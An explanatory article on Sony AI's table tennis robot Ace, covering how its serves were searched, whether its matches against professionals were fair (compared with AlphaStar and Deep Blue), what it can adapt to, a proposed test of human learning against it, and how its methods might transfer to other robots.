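For the April 2025 matches, Sony AI looked for serves with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution. The algorithm tested a set of serving movements in the simulator, kept the best, and combined and altered them to produce the next set. The team was looking for qualities such as high speed and spin.

In 2026 the team switched to Bayesian optimisation, which makes better use of each test. The program builds a statistical model of what makes a serve competitive and uses it to estimate how good untried serves will be. It then tests serves that have high estimates and differ considerably from those already tried, and updates the model with the results. Favouring unfamiliar serves keeps the program from testing only slight variations of one good serve.

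The team then tested the best serves on the real robot, where some failed. In 2025 the simulator had used the same toss for every serve, but real tosses vary, and a serve tuned to one toss may fail with another. The 2026 search used a range of tosses, so it favoured serves that worked with all of them. The team discarded far fewer serves after testing them on the real robot, which left Ace with more variety. Sony AI also mirrored every serve so Ace could serve from either side of the court.

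Speed and spin are only a rough guide to whether a serve will win points. Ace's high-spin serves, for example, did poorly in February 2026. The simulator could produce serves that were physically difficult to return, but engineers had to study results against people to find out which ones worked.

### Skill, tactics and strategy

In Sony AI's April post, Stone divides table tennis into three levels. Skill is the ability to move the joints and produce power or spin. Tactics are choices within a rally, such as where to place the ball and how fast to hit it. Strategy is planning over a whole match. Stone says the *Nature* paper concentrates on skill, "and that's where most of the reinforcement learning is", while tactics and strategy have room for improvement.

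Spranger gave O'Brien a different emphasis. The goal, he said, was to win through AI, through decision-making and tactics "and, to some extent, skill".

Ace's design fits Stone's description better. Reinforcement learning produced the strokes, a sampling procedure picks the aim and type of spin, and engineers refined the choice of serves. The network may have learned some tactics along with the strokes, since it decides how hard to hit and, with free spin, probably what spin to use. But Sony AI has not described any part of Ace that learned to plan a rally or a match.

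Unlike Ace, AlphaGo needed no physical skill, and everything it learned helped it choose moves. Ace does not search ahead as AlphaGo did, or compare shots by how the opponent might respond.

Ace and AlphaGo have more in common in their training. AlphaGo's value network did much the same job as Ace's critic, but AlphaGo kept using it during games, while Ace plays without its critic. Both systems used reinforcement learning, but Ace mostly learned skills that AlphaGo never needed, and it has little of the ability to look ahead that made AlphaGo strong.

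### Habits and shots that nobody planned

Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would do better to move back from the table. Dürr says in Sony AI's April post that this habit "just emerged" during training and that the team does not particularly like it, because it may limit the variety of Ace's shots. He expects the timing to become more human as the policy explores more alternatives in training.

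Ace may hit the ball soon after the bounce because it reacts so quickly that it has little need to wait. An early hit also leaves less time for errors in the predicted path after the bounce to grow. To help Ace cope with faster shots, Sony AI introduced a reward for getting into position early. That reward should discourage early hits, because it increases with the time between the bounce and the hit.

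A film from the *Nature* paper, which accompanies AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026), shows Ace's arm changing course in a split second after the ball clips the net. Such balls are rare and hard to simulate, and Sony AI takes the response as evidence that Ace can generalise to unusual situations. The policy keeps correcting its stroke as new readings arrive, so it may respond to a deflected ball much as it would to any other ball on that path.

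Ace also surprised Kinjiro Nakamura, who played table tennis at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics, with a backspin shot. "No one else would have been able to do that," he told the researchers, in a remark O'Brien quotes from the paper. His reaction suggests that training in simulation led Ace to a stroke outside normal human practice, though one expert's reaction can't establish that no player has ever hit such a shot. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised people because it chose that move, while Nakamura was impressed that the shot was physically possible. After seeing Ace play it, he thought a person might be able to do it too.

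## Whether the contest was fair to the human players

Ace and its opponents played by nearly the same rules, but the rules of table tennis were written for humans. They specify the size of the table and the form of the serve, but not how many cameras a player may use or where the cameras may be.

### What a fair comparison requires

People usually call a game unfair when something that should not affect the result gives one side a large advantage. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess match in which the stronger weightlifter starts with better pieces. Fairness depends on what the game is meant to test, so strength can fairly decide a weightlifting contest but not a chess match.

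Canaan and colleagues reviewed contests between machines and people in board games and video games and listed seven ways the two sides can differ. The table applies their list to Ace.

| Kind of fairness | What it asks | Ace's matches |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides sense the game in the same way? | Ace had twelve cameras around the court, and its opponents had two eyes at one end of it |
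| Output | Can both act with the same speed, strength and precision? | Shot speeds were similar by 2026, but Ace had less spin, one arm and no legs |
| Experience | Have both played as much, under the same conditions? | Ace had played millions of virtual rallies, and its opponents had played people for years |
| Knowledge | Do both have the same information compiled by others? | Ace's training used recorded human shots |
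| Compute | Do both have the same computing power? | No agreed measure covers both a brain and a computer |
| Psychological | Do fear, stress and fatigue affect both? | They affected only the people |
| Common sense | Do both have the same general knowledge of the world? | The people had far more, but it is of little use in a rally |

In contests between people, sports bodies mostly regulate the first two, for example with weight classes and drug bans, and treat differences in the other five as part of a player's skill. Canaan and colleagues note that people admire a player who handles stress well or calculates further ahead, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine. They conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be more or less a flesh-and-blood human with a human past. No robot can meet that standard, so one can only work out which differences remain and how much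 they affected the result.

Differences in sensing and movement hardly matter in board games. A camera and a robot arm would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player. These differences matter much more in sport, as Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) argue about robot football in *The human in the loop*. In chess and Go, the computer could choose its move by any means, and if it won, it was better at the game. But nobody would be impressed by a robot goalkeeper that was unbeatable because it was the size and shape of the goal.

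Peter Stone, now Sony AI's chief scientist, was one of the two lead writers of that passage. In 2010 he and two colleagues proposed limits on the speed, strength and precision of robot footballers so that they would count as human-like. Under the proposal, the robots could communicate with each other only through sounds that people can hear.

### The dispute over AlphaStar

The most thorough argument about fairness so far concerns StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or a better view of the game. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for Komincz, and its average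 reaction time was 350 milliseconds.

Many players did not believe this explanation. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, went through the recordings and found the averages misleading. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions a minute over five seconds, and Komincz at 615. But Komincz's peak came early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when nearly every action mattered.

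Korzekwa also looked at 15 matches between professionals, who typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat. Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in every game it won against Komincz, and Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the result. DeepMind had already noted, in an update to its announcement five days after publication, that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

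AlphaStar could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. In January 2019 Komincz beat a version that had to move the camera too. The narrower view may have contributed to the loss, but the new version had also trained for only half as long, and Komincz may have found a weakness that the earlier versions shared.

DeepMind then set stricter limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) states that there is no generally accepted idea of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers, so DeepMind consulted professional players and the game's developer. The new AlphaStar had to use a camera view, could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and acted about 110 milliseconds after seeing something.

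Vinyals and colleagues also measured how some of these limits affected AlphaStar's play. With the camera view, a version trained only to imitate people won 87% of games against the strongest built-in opponent they tested, compared with 96% without the camera view. Raising or removing the limit on actions made AlphaStar weaker. They suggest it may have spent its training perfecting fast manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. Wünsch, who had become a co-author, said playing the restricted version felt "very fair".

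Under these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. But its best rating, 6,275, was slightly below Wünsch's rating of about 6,335, even though an earlier version had beaten him 5–0. The comparison is rough, because Wünsch played those five games with a faction he did not normally use, and the later version had to handle more maps and more kinds of opponent. Even so, it suggests that the ten straight wins in 2018 exaggerated AlphaStar's lead over professionals.

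In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the program's developers, explains that such limits are worth imposing because changing how a player interacts with a game can turn it into a different game. Without a time limit, chess becomes a problem of brute-force search, and with a microsecond per move it becomes a contest in writing efficient code.

### Ace's advantages and handicaps

Ace's biggest advantage is in sensing. It measures the ball from all round the court, and its latency is less than a tenth of an elite player's. Good servers disguise their spin with misleading racket movements, but this doesn't work against Ace because, according to Sony AI, it tracks the ball and not the opponent. For the same reason, Ace misses the cues that people take from an opponent's stroke before the ball leaves the racket.

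Ace has no legs and slides on its base, so it never loses its balance or missteps. Rossi and colleagues cite a survey of people involved in RoboCup, who rated locomotion both the most important and most difficult research area in preparing robots to play against people. In 2024, the human-sized robots in RoboCup still needed a handler walking behind to catch them.

The symmetrical arm helps too. Players often aim at an opponent's body, where it is awkward to choose between forehand and backhand, but Ace does not have to choose. Hirano told Sony AI that whether she played to the side or the middle, "it felt like it was already waiting there".

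The arm's limited reach is a handicap for Ace. Sony AI designed it to cover a 3.6-metre square, which ends about 2.2 metres behind the table if it begins at the net. A person playing on a 14-metre court has more than 5 metres behind the table and can retreat to return a smash. Ace has to return hard shots from close to the table, although its quick reactions make this less of a problem than it would be for a person.

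Ace's other handicap in movement is that it serves with one arm. This does not seem to have hurt it much, since in April 2025 it won twice as many points directly from serves as the elite players did. Its lack of extreme spin is probably a bigger disadvantage against professionals.

### An opponent without nerves

Several opponents found Ace hard to play against because they could not read it. Mayuka Taira, who lost to Ace in December 2025, said in comments published by Onmanorama that Ace shows no emotion, so "it's impossible to sense what kind of shots it dislikes".

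Hirano said that against a person, she thinks about where the opponent expects the next serve and sends it somewhere else. When she is ahead, she attacks more because she expects the other player to be discouraged. When she is behind, she plays her normal game and waits for the opponent to get nervous about winning. None of this worked against Ace, which she said "just resets" after a mistake.

Similarly, Komincz told DeepMind after losing to AlphaStar that he had realised how much his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

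These players describe losing something they could use against an opponent, which is different from being affected by their own nerves. Kasparov mentioned fear and the need for rest after playing Deep Blue, and Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo, said psychological factors may be "the weakest part of human beings". Canaan and colleagues see no sensible way to compensate for this. A programmer could make a machine play worse at tense moments, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best player possible.

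Human players could not use much of their skill at reading an opponent against Ace, which is a better reason to call the matches unequal than Ace's calmness. Calmness is a virtue in a human player, so it seems odd to count it as an unfair advantage for Ace. But Ace cannot read an opponent's state of mind either. Sony AI has not described any way for it to notice that an opponent is tired or discouraged.

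It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the results. Taira and Hirano had both lost, and Sony AI supplied their comments. Being unreadable may have made Ace harder to beat, but it was clearly not enough to win matches, since Ono won all six games against an equally unreadable Ace in March 2026.

### Billingsley's objection and Spranger's reply

When John Billingsley complained about "sledgehammer techniques", he mainly meant Ace's all-seeing cameras. He also told O'Brien that Sony had approached the task "mob-handed", a British expression meaning in a large group.

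The match record does not support his view that a two-eyed human had little chance. Professionals won both of their matches in April 2025 and seven of the 24 in 2026. The contest could still have been unfair, since Ace's advantage may have decided some of the matches it won.

Michael Spranger's remarks in the same article serve as a reply to Billingsley, though he was not answering him directly. He said the team had tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's, so that it had to win "by actually playing the game". He wanted to avoid a ball-sucking machine, which would be the table tennis equivalent of the goal-sized goalkeeper.

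This reply is convincing about the arm. Sony AI modelled the arm's speed and reach on those of advanced players, and Ace did not win by overpowering the professionals, even with stronger motors.

In his reply, Spranger mentioned speed and reach but no attempt to limit what Ace could see or how quickly it could react. Sony AI advertises Ace's advantage in sensing on its project website, though the same heading contradicts itself by describing Ace's vision as both "superhuman perception" and "seeing like a professional athlete". RoboCup's Humanoid League has stricter rules. It requires robots to move and sense in human-like ways, and Ace would meet neither requirement.

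After their first matches, DeepMind restricted AlphaStar's view and speed of action, while Sony AI slightly increased Ace's lead in reaction time. Sony AI had less reason to limit its system, since Ace had lost to both professionals and AlphaStar had won all ten of its matches.

Spranger also said that he wanted Ace to win through decision-making and tactics. But Ace chooses its aim and spin largely by sampling, and it does not hit harder than professionals. Its advantage is probably that it returns the ball reliably, which fits Hirano's remark that it makes no mistakes in a steady rally. That reliability comes partly from the strokes it learned and partly from predicting the ball's path early and precisely, and the match results do not show how much each contributes.

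Sony AI could test this by handicapping Ace's senses, much as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's camera, but it reports no such test on its website or in its June post. If the team only delayed Ace's readings by 210 milliseconds, Ace would be worse off than an elite human player, because it would react as slowly but couldn't watch the opponent's stroke. A fairer test would place the cameras at Ace's end of the table, add the delay and retrain the robot with a view of its opponent.

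Even if a machine's reaction time matched a person's, people might still dispute whether the contest was fair. Canaan and colleagues discuss OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2 with a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly that of a person. One AI researcher who watched it play still thought that it interrupted opponents' spells and coordinated its own in ways that seemed impossible for people.

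### Which claims depend on fairness

Fairness matters most to the claim that Ace plays better than people. If "better" means winning more matches under the rules, Ace's results count regardless of its cameras. But people who call someone a better table tennis player usually also mean that the person is better at reading spin, anticipating, moving and choosing shots. Ace reads spin with equipment no person has, moves without legs, and chooses shots in a fairly crude way, so its wins are much weaker evidence that it is better in this sense.

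Korzekwa takes a similar view of AI in general. Everyone already knows that computers can be faster than people and keep track of more things at once, so a win that depends on those abilities is less interesting than one that depends on better decisions.

Concerns about fairness do much less to weaken the claim that Ace was the first robot to reach expert level in table tennis, because earlier robots had unfair advantages too. DeepMind's table tennis robot tracked its opponents' paddles and never had to serve, yet it lost to every advanced player it met. Good sensing was clearly not enough to beat experts, though a machine like Ace may need it.

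Canaan and colleagues note that abilities that seem unfair in a game, such as taking in more information than a person could, may be what a practical task needs. For example, a factory that wants a fast robot has no reason to slow down its vision.

Deep Blue also calculated faster than a human, but few people would say this meant it wasn't playing chess. Critics at the time questioned what its win meant. Canaan and colleagues quote a magazine article that dismissed the machine's "brute force" in the first game as "not artificial intelligence" but found brilliance in its play in the second.

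Anyone who accepts Deep Blue's win as a win at chess should accept Ace's wins as wins at table tennis. Both machines used inhuman means to do a large part of what their game requires, which is calculating in chess and reading the ball in table tennis. But Deep Blue and Kasparov could both see the whole board, while Ace's cameras gave it information about the ball that its opponents could not get. In that respect Ace is more like the early version of AlphaStar, which had a view of the map that DeepMind later took away.

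## What Ace can and cannot adapt to

Sony AI often describes Ace as adaptive. In its press release, it writes that table tennis demands "continuous adaptation to an unpredictable opponent" and that Ace's control system was built for "rapid adaptation". On the project website, it adds that Ace continually updates its "strike trajectory and strategy" during a rally. Euronews' *A robot Sony built with AI is defeating human pros* (2026) also reported that reinforcement learning lets the robot adapt during rallies.

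Ace adjusts very well within a single stroke, but Sony AI has not described it learning anything during a match.

| Time scale | What changes | What causes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Within a stroke | The racket's path | New readings of the ball |
| From shot to shot | The aim and type of spin | Sampling from a fixed set of skills |
| Over a match | Nothing that Sony AI has described | – |
| Between matches | The network, simulator, serves and arm | Sony AI's engineers |
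| From task to task | Nothing, since Ace only plays table tennis | – |

### Within a stroke

The best evidence that Ace can adapt comes from balls that clip the net. The touch changes the ball's speed, direction and spin, making any earlier prediction of its path useless. Walia describes a rally against an elite player in which Ace reacted almost instantly to such a ball, returned it and won the point. The film AIhub published shows the arm changing course after a similar touch.

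Ace is good at this because it reacts much faster than a person. The net is 1.37 metres from the end of the table, so a ball that leaves the net at 5 metres per second covers that distance in about 270 milliseconds, ignoring drag. With its latency of 20 milliseconds, Ace has about 250 milliseconds left to move, while a person who takes 230 milliseconds to react has about 45. At 10 metres per second, the ball would pass the end of the table before the person had reacted. Ace would still have almost 120 milliseconds to move, and its cameras would record about 27 new positions between the net and the end of the table.

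Ace's spin estimate may take longer to recover. Ace averages up to 45 readings, which cover 60 milliseconds, so readings from before the touch could distort the estimate unless the software detects that the ball has hit something.

Sony AI reasonably treats these returns as evidence that Ace can generalise to unusual situations. A robot that relied too much on its earlier readings would swing at the ball's predicted position, and Ace evidently does not. The film and Walia's example show that Ace can return net balls, but not how reliably. Sony AI has not published how many Ace faced or how many it returned.

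Ace also does not learn from this kind of adaptation. Playing a point does not change the network that turns readings into commands, so if ten balls in a row clipped the net, Ace would be no better prepared for the tenth than for the first.

### During a match

To learn during a match, Ace would have to use information from earlier points in later ones. For example, it might choose a skill more often after winning points with it, or stop using a serve that the opponent had begun to attack.

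Nothing in Sony AI's posts or on its website suggests that Ace learns about its opponent and adapts its play. It chooses each shot by sampling from its skills, and it takes its serves from a set that the team prepared in advance. Sampling would vary Ace's shots even if it had learned nothing about its opponent, so the variation is not evidence of adaptation.

The website's phrase about updating strategy does not contradict this, because Sony AI writes that the updates are based on the ball's flight and spin, which are facts about the current shot, not the player who hit it. In its April blog post, Sony AI goes further and says that Ace "blends these layers seamlessly", meaning skill, tactics and strategy over a whole match. But Stone says in the same post that tactics and strategy still have room for improvement.

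Other table tennis robots respond to their opponents more directly. DeepMind's robot changed its preference for each skill after every shot. The humanoid in *From Hitter to Player* accounts for where its opponent is standing, but it has no lasting model of the opponent, so it cannot remember that a particular person struggles with deep shots to the backhand, for example.

A match also gives a robot very little to learn from. Ace's 2026 matches averaged 37 points, and the opponent served about half, so Ace had about 19 serves to return per match. If it sampled its nine skills equally often, it would try each about twice. Even a skill that wins 60% of points will lose two in a row 16% of the time, so a robot that dropped a skill after two failures would often drop a good one. To learn usefully in a single match, Ace would need to start with good estimates of what works and adjust them cautiously.

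### Takenaka's serve

Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both won and lost against Ace, found a weakness in the way it returned serves. According to comments Dunham reported, a simple serve with little spin drew a simple return that Takenaka could attack. Players call this a third-ball attack because the serve is the first shot and the return is the second.

Ace could get easy serves back, but it had trouble returning them well, even though it can return difficult ones. This may be because a ball that arrives with backspin is already turning in the direction it needs for a topspin return. When a ball arrives without spin, the racket has to create all the rotation, and producing heavy spin is one of Ace's weaker points.

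A plain serve also takes away much of Ace's advantage in sensing, because there is hardly any spin to measure.

A human who kept losing points to the same serve would probably try a different return after a while. If Ace learns nothing during a match, that serve should keep working until the engineers retrain the robot.

The weakness is fairly mild. DeepMind's robot could not return heavy backspin at all, and the trick that people used against Go programs usually won them the game. Takenaka only got a better chance to attack from the serve, and still lost some matches. It is unclear whether the weakness remains, because Takenaka's last known matches against Ace were in December 2025, and Sony AI has since changed the policy, the arm and the way Ace varies its returns. The company has not published Ace's results by type of serve, which would show whether the changes helped.

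### Between matches

Ace adapts most between matches, when its engineers modify it. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation of its performance, told Sony AI that the team learns something from each new opponent, or that opponents "reveal flaws that weren't visible before". For example, the team discovered the error in the simulator's model of drag only once Ace was playing people strong enough to make it hit harder smashes.

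The team then retrains the robot, partly on shots from its matches. In its June post, Sony AI says it could make most improvements this way instead of redesigning Ace. The cycle can take only a few weeks, as it did when the team replaced Ace's less successful serves between February and March 2026.

Human players also do much of their learning between matches, with help from coaches who study what went wrong. The main difference is that a person can start to adjust during the match in which the problem appears. Ace also depends on people to show it stronger play.

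Maeda's remark suggests that Ace has flaws nobody has found yet. If almost every new opponent still revealed something, the next one probably would too. Sony AI has named only 21 people who have played Ace, 13 on its website and eight in the June post. It gives the rankings and clubs of the eight professionals but not their playing styles, so it is hard to tell how much those styles varied. Ace might, for instance, have little experience against defensive players who stand far from the table and return repeated attacks with heavy backspin.

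Retraining can also correct only the flaws that the team knows about or that appear in the shots it has collected. Ace could therefore respond poorly to an unusual serve, even after practising on thousands of more ordinary ones.

### Other tasks and conditions

Ace can only play table tennis. Its arm ends in a racket and a cup for the ball, and its network has learned only to return balls over a net. A good table tennis player can pick up a tennis racket and play tennis, though badly, but Ace would need a new arm, simulator and training to play at all. AlphaZero also had to train separately for chess, shogi and Go, although the same learning method worked for all three.

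Changes within table tennis could also cause difficulties. Sony AI fitted its simulator to a particular kind of ball, table and racket rubber, and the event cameras measure spin from the ball's logo. When the sport adopted a larger ball in 2000, players had to adjust to its slower flight and weaker spin. A similar change would probably require the team to measure the new ball's behaviour and retrain Ace.

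How much change Ace could tolerate without retraining is an open question. Sony AI has published no tests with a different type of ball, a worn racket or a partner in doubles. Such tests would be easier to arrange than matches against professionals and would better measure adaptability in the ordinary sense.

### Do people learn to beat Ace?

If Ace does not adapt during a match but its opponents do, they should do better as they get used to it. The published results provide little evidence about this because nearly all come from people who were new to the robot. All eight professionals in the 2026 record were playing Ace for the first time, and 22 of their 24 matches took place on their first day against it. They also could not prepare by watching the films released with the *Nature* paper, which came out the day after the last match. Kasparov had complained of a similar problem with Deep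 Blue.

Yamato Kawamata has been playing Ace since late 2023, and Sony AI lists four elite players who have faced it more than once. Sony AI has not published a series of results for any of them.

The only detailed evidence comes from the order of the 2026 matches. Ace won six of its eight first matches against a player (75%) and 11 of the 16 later ones (69%). The table gives Ace's results against each player and its share of the points, calculated from the scores in Sony AI's June post on the assumption that the post lists the matches in the order they were played.

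| Opponent | Ace's results in order | Share of points, first match | Share of points, later matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | Won, won, won | 67% | 59% |
| Shiomi | Won, lost, won, won; then won, won | 69% | 60% |
| Ono | Lost, lost, lost | 42% | 34% |
| Okano | Won, won | 69% | 88% |
| Kihara | Won, won, won | 85% | 63% |
| Ryuzaki | Won, lost, lost | 81% | 47% |
| Igarashi | Lost, won | 46% | 59% |
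| Hirano | Won, won | 71% | 69% |
| **Total** | **17 wins, 7 losses** | **63%** | **57%** |

(The semicolon separates Shiomi's two sessions, which were almost three weeks apart.)

Ryuzaki's results look as if he was working out how to beat the robot, since he scored only five points in the first match and then won the next two. Igarashi's results suggest the opposite, because he won his first match and lost his second. Either player's results, taken alone, could support a convincing story.

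The difference in win rates is too small to mean anything. Igarashi won his first match 11–10 in the deciding game. If Ace had won that last point, it would have won seven of eight first matches. One more loss would have made its record in first matches worse than its record in later ones. Shiomi also has extra weight in the later record, having played five of those 16 matches. Counting only each player's first two matches, Ace won six of the eight first matches and five of the eight second matches.

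Six of the eight players won a larger share of points after the first match, which is a stronger hint that people improve. But if every player were equally likely to do better or worse, at least six of the eight would do better about one time in seven, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

More matches of the same kind would not necessarily settle the matter. Most of the later matches took place on the same day as the first, so a player's warming up could look like learning, and tiredness could hide it, while Ace is affected by neither. The sessions also varied in length, and one that continued because a player had just started winning would distort the comparison.

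Shiomi is the only professional with published results from two separate days. Ace won 59% of the points against her in February and 66% in March, but the team had changed Ace's serves in between, so she was not playing quite the same opponent.

Matches against other robots provide similar hints. Opponents of DeepMind's robot did better from the second game on, once they had noticed its trouble with backspin. A recreational player lost three games to the humanoid in *From Hitter to Player* by 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. Three games against one person are weak evidence, but the shrinking margin is what one would expect if only the person was learning.

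### A test that could settle it

A better test would be a long series between Ace and the same group of players. Sony AI would have to keep the network, the odds of choosing each skill, the set of serves, the cameras and the arm unchanged throughout. It would also have to set the number of games in advance, so that nobody could end the series when the results suited them.

A test could have 12 professionals who had never faced Ace each play it on ten separate days, four games a day. Each should be someone who wins about half the points against it, because a player who loses almost every point, or almost none, has little room to show a change. The test would total 480 games, about nine times as many as in the 2026 record.

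The result to watch would be Ace's share of the points, which reveals small changes sooner than wins and losses do. The number of points needed at the start of the series, and again at the end, is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is Ace's average share and *d* is the change to be detected. The two numbers in brackets give an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For a fall from 55% to 50%, *n* is about 1,560 points, or 93 games of the length played in 2026. The players' first two days would provide 96 games, and their last two days another 96. By comparison, the eight first matches in 2026 provided 275 points.

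The formula treats points as independent, and players will differ in how quickly they learn, so the real test might need more people. Results from the days in between would show whether Ace's share fell gradually or dropped suddenly when someone found a trick like Takenaka's.

Spreading the games over ten days would separate learning from warming up. A player who was only warming up would start each day at about the same level, while one who had learned something would play better at the start of the tenth day than at the start of the first. Tiredness should affect the last game of each day similarly.

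The players might also improve for reasons unrelated to Ace, or the robot might get worse as its parts wear. To check for wear, Sony AI could bring in a second group of newcomers at the end. If they did no better against Ace than the first group did on its first day, the robot had probably not declined. Regular matches against the same human opponents would show whether the first group had become better at table tennis in general.

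The last step would be to switch some of the experienced players to a retrained version of Ace without telling them. If their gains disappeared, they had learned the faults of one version, and Sony AI could stay ahead by retraining often. If the gains remained, they had learned something more general, such as how to play without cues from an opponent's face and body.

Sony AI could also let the experienced players tell some of the newcomers what they found. Professionals study their opponents, and several people used the trick against Go programs after a specially trained program had revealed it. If the advice gave those newcomers a clear advantage on their first day, Ace's results against strangers would overstate how well it would do on a professional tour, where opponents have time to study it.

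## What carries over to other robots

Sony AI built Ace to play one sport but expects the research behind it to be useful in factories and other workplaces. Some of the methods already work on other robots, including humanoids that play table tennis, though none plays nearly as well as Ace. There is much less evidence that skill at table tennis helps a robot assemble parts or fold clothes.

### Sony's case for wider use

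Spranger points out that factory robots are very fast but repeat the same movement. He told O'Brien that speed is a fundamental problem in robotics, especially where a robot's surroundings are not fixed. He thinks Ace shows that training can make robots "fast in uncertain environments that constantly change", and he expects such technology to play a role in manufacturing and other industries.

In its press release, Sony AI says the research lays the groundwork for AI that can "safely and reliably operate in dynamic physical environments". Walia says today's industrial robots mostly do highly structured tasks and cope badly with irregular objects. Most also stand behind safety barriers, because they cannot react quickly or reliably enough when a person does something unexpected. Walia thinks Ace's kind of prediction and control could help with both problems.

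Ace's matches support the claim about speed, but the robot's surroundings change less than Spranger's description suggests. Every shot is different, while the table, net, type of ball and camera positions stay the same.

The matches are weaker evidence about safety. According to Mukai and colleagues, players in Ace's matches, unlike those under the international rules, may not enter the opponent's side of the court and do not change ends, so Ace has played near people only with a table in between. Its racket can move at 22 metres per second. At that speed, it would travel about 44 centimetres during the robot's latency, before Ace began to respond to a hand in the way, and the 180-gram racket alone would carry about as much energy as a 1-kilogram weight dropped from 4.4 metres.

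Ace avoids hitting the table and itself, but Sony AI says the robot tracks the ball and not the opponent. Fast reactions would help a robot that worked beside people, but it would also need to detect them reliably and move gently enough that a collision did no harm.

### Which parts another robot could use

Ace combines several technologies, and some would be much easier to reuse than others.

| Part of Ace | What another robot could reuse | What would have to change |
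|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Sensors, and mirrors that follow a small, fast object | Software that finds the ball and reads its logo |
| Court | Fixed cameras, if the robot stays in one place | Almost everything, if the robot moves around |
| Training method | Nearly all of it | Rewards and practice situations |
| Physics models | The use of learned corrections to equations | All measurements of the ball, table and racket |
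| Arm | Methods for saving weight and modelling the joints | The arm itself, for most jobs |

The training method carries over most easily, and other teams were using it before Sony AI published its results. Three groups that built humanoid table tennis robots also trained a policy in simulation with a critic that received extra information. One group, Hu, Chen and colleagues (*PACE*, 2025), gave the critic the ball's exact velocity, the time until it arrived and whether the ball was touching the paddle. The general method dates from at least 2018, but Ace is good evidence that it can work at a professional level of play.

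The physics models carry over less well, because Sony AI fitted them to one kind of ball, table and racket rubber. Huxiu's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains the choice between equations and learning by how much effort each takes. Engineers can easily write equations for gravity and air resistance, so a robot has little need to learn them. The movements of a humanoid with 29 joints are very hard to describe in equations, so it is easier to let the robot learn them by falling over millions of times in simulation.

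Simulators can also work with less exact measurements. One team teaching a humanoid robot to play tennis varied how much speed the ball kept after a bounce, from 71% to 79%, during training so that the policy would work anywhere in that range. For a warehouse robot that handles thousands of objects, this would probably be more practical than measuring each one as carefully as Sony AI measured a table tennis ball.

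Ace's arm is highly specialised. Mukai and colleagues write that no industrial robot on the market has the acceleration, speed and reach to compete with professionals. But Ace carries only a racket, while many factory robots have to lift heavy parts.

Engineers could use Sony AI's method of modelling the arm on any robot that records its commands and joint positions. The team compared the commands sent to each joint with the joint's actual movement and fitted a simple model that included the delay between them. For one joint, in the fastest part of a stroke, the model's error was 12% of the gap between the command and the movement.

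Sony AI has also put the same six-jointed arm on a different base. Its Zurich office did not have room for Ace's two sliding axes, so the team there replaced one of them with a rotating axis. This can make the racket faster, but many movements need more torque. All the matches against professionals used the Tokyo version, and the hardware paper gives no match results for the Zurich version.

Ace's reliance on cameras around the court is the biggest obstacle to applying its approach to a robot that moves around. A factory could install cameras around a fixed workstation, but a robot in a home or on a construction site would have to carry its own. Those cameras would shake and turn with the robot, and would see everything from one side. Sony's case is therefore stronger for manufacturing than for the homes, hospitals and construction sites that Walia mentions.

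Torrente and colleagues report that Ace plans each serve in simulation and carries it out without feedback, much as a conventional factory robot follows a fixed path. These serves still helped Ace win more than half of the rallies it started in some matches. Fixed movements work well when the robot controls the object from the beginning, as it does in many factory jobs.

### Why handling objects is a different problem

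Jan Peters, a roboticist who has worked on table tennis since at least 2010, argues that the sport leaves other problems unsolved, such as manipulating objects. His research influenced one of the humanoid projects.

One difference is how long the contact lasts. A racket touches the ball for about a thousandth of a second, after which the robot can no longer control it. A robot that screws on a lid has to keep adjusting its grip for several seconds, because the lid slips if it presses too lightly and something may break if it presses too hard. Touch matters a great deal in such a task, but Ace can play without feeling the ball.

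Objects also vary much more than table tennis balls do. Nine numbers describe almost everything Ace needs to know about an incoming ball, three each for its position, velocity and spin. A crumpled shirt takes many more numbers to describe, and it changes shape whenever the robot touches it. In *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), a report by the Beijing News, Cao Xu, a vice-president at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, says that table tennis involves a rigid object while folding clothes involves a soft one. He still expects techniques from both to end up in the same underlying models.

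The goals of household tasks are also harder to define. A simulator can check whether a ball landed on the table and reward the policy immediately. A tidy kitchen is much harder to score, because the right place for a cup depends on who lives there.

Ping Luo, who leads the University of Hong Kong's table tennis robot team, is more optimistic. In Zhang (2026), *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, he suggests thinking of the table as a work surface. A robot that can act quickly and precisely there might later sort, clean or handle industrial goods, which often move far more slowly than a ball.

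Luo's argument works best for tasks such as knocking faulty items off a conveyor belt, which, like table tennis, involve rigid objects, short contacts and a clear measure of success. A robot folding a shirt would have more time to plan because the cloth moves more slowly than a ball, but it would still need to predict how the cloth would move.

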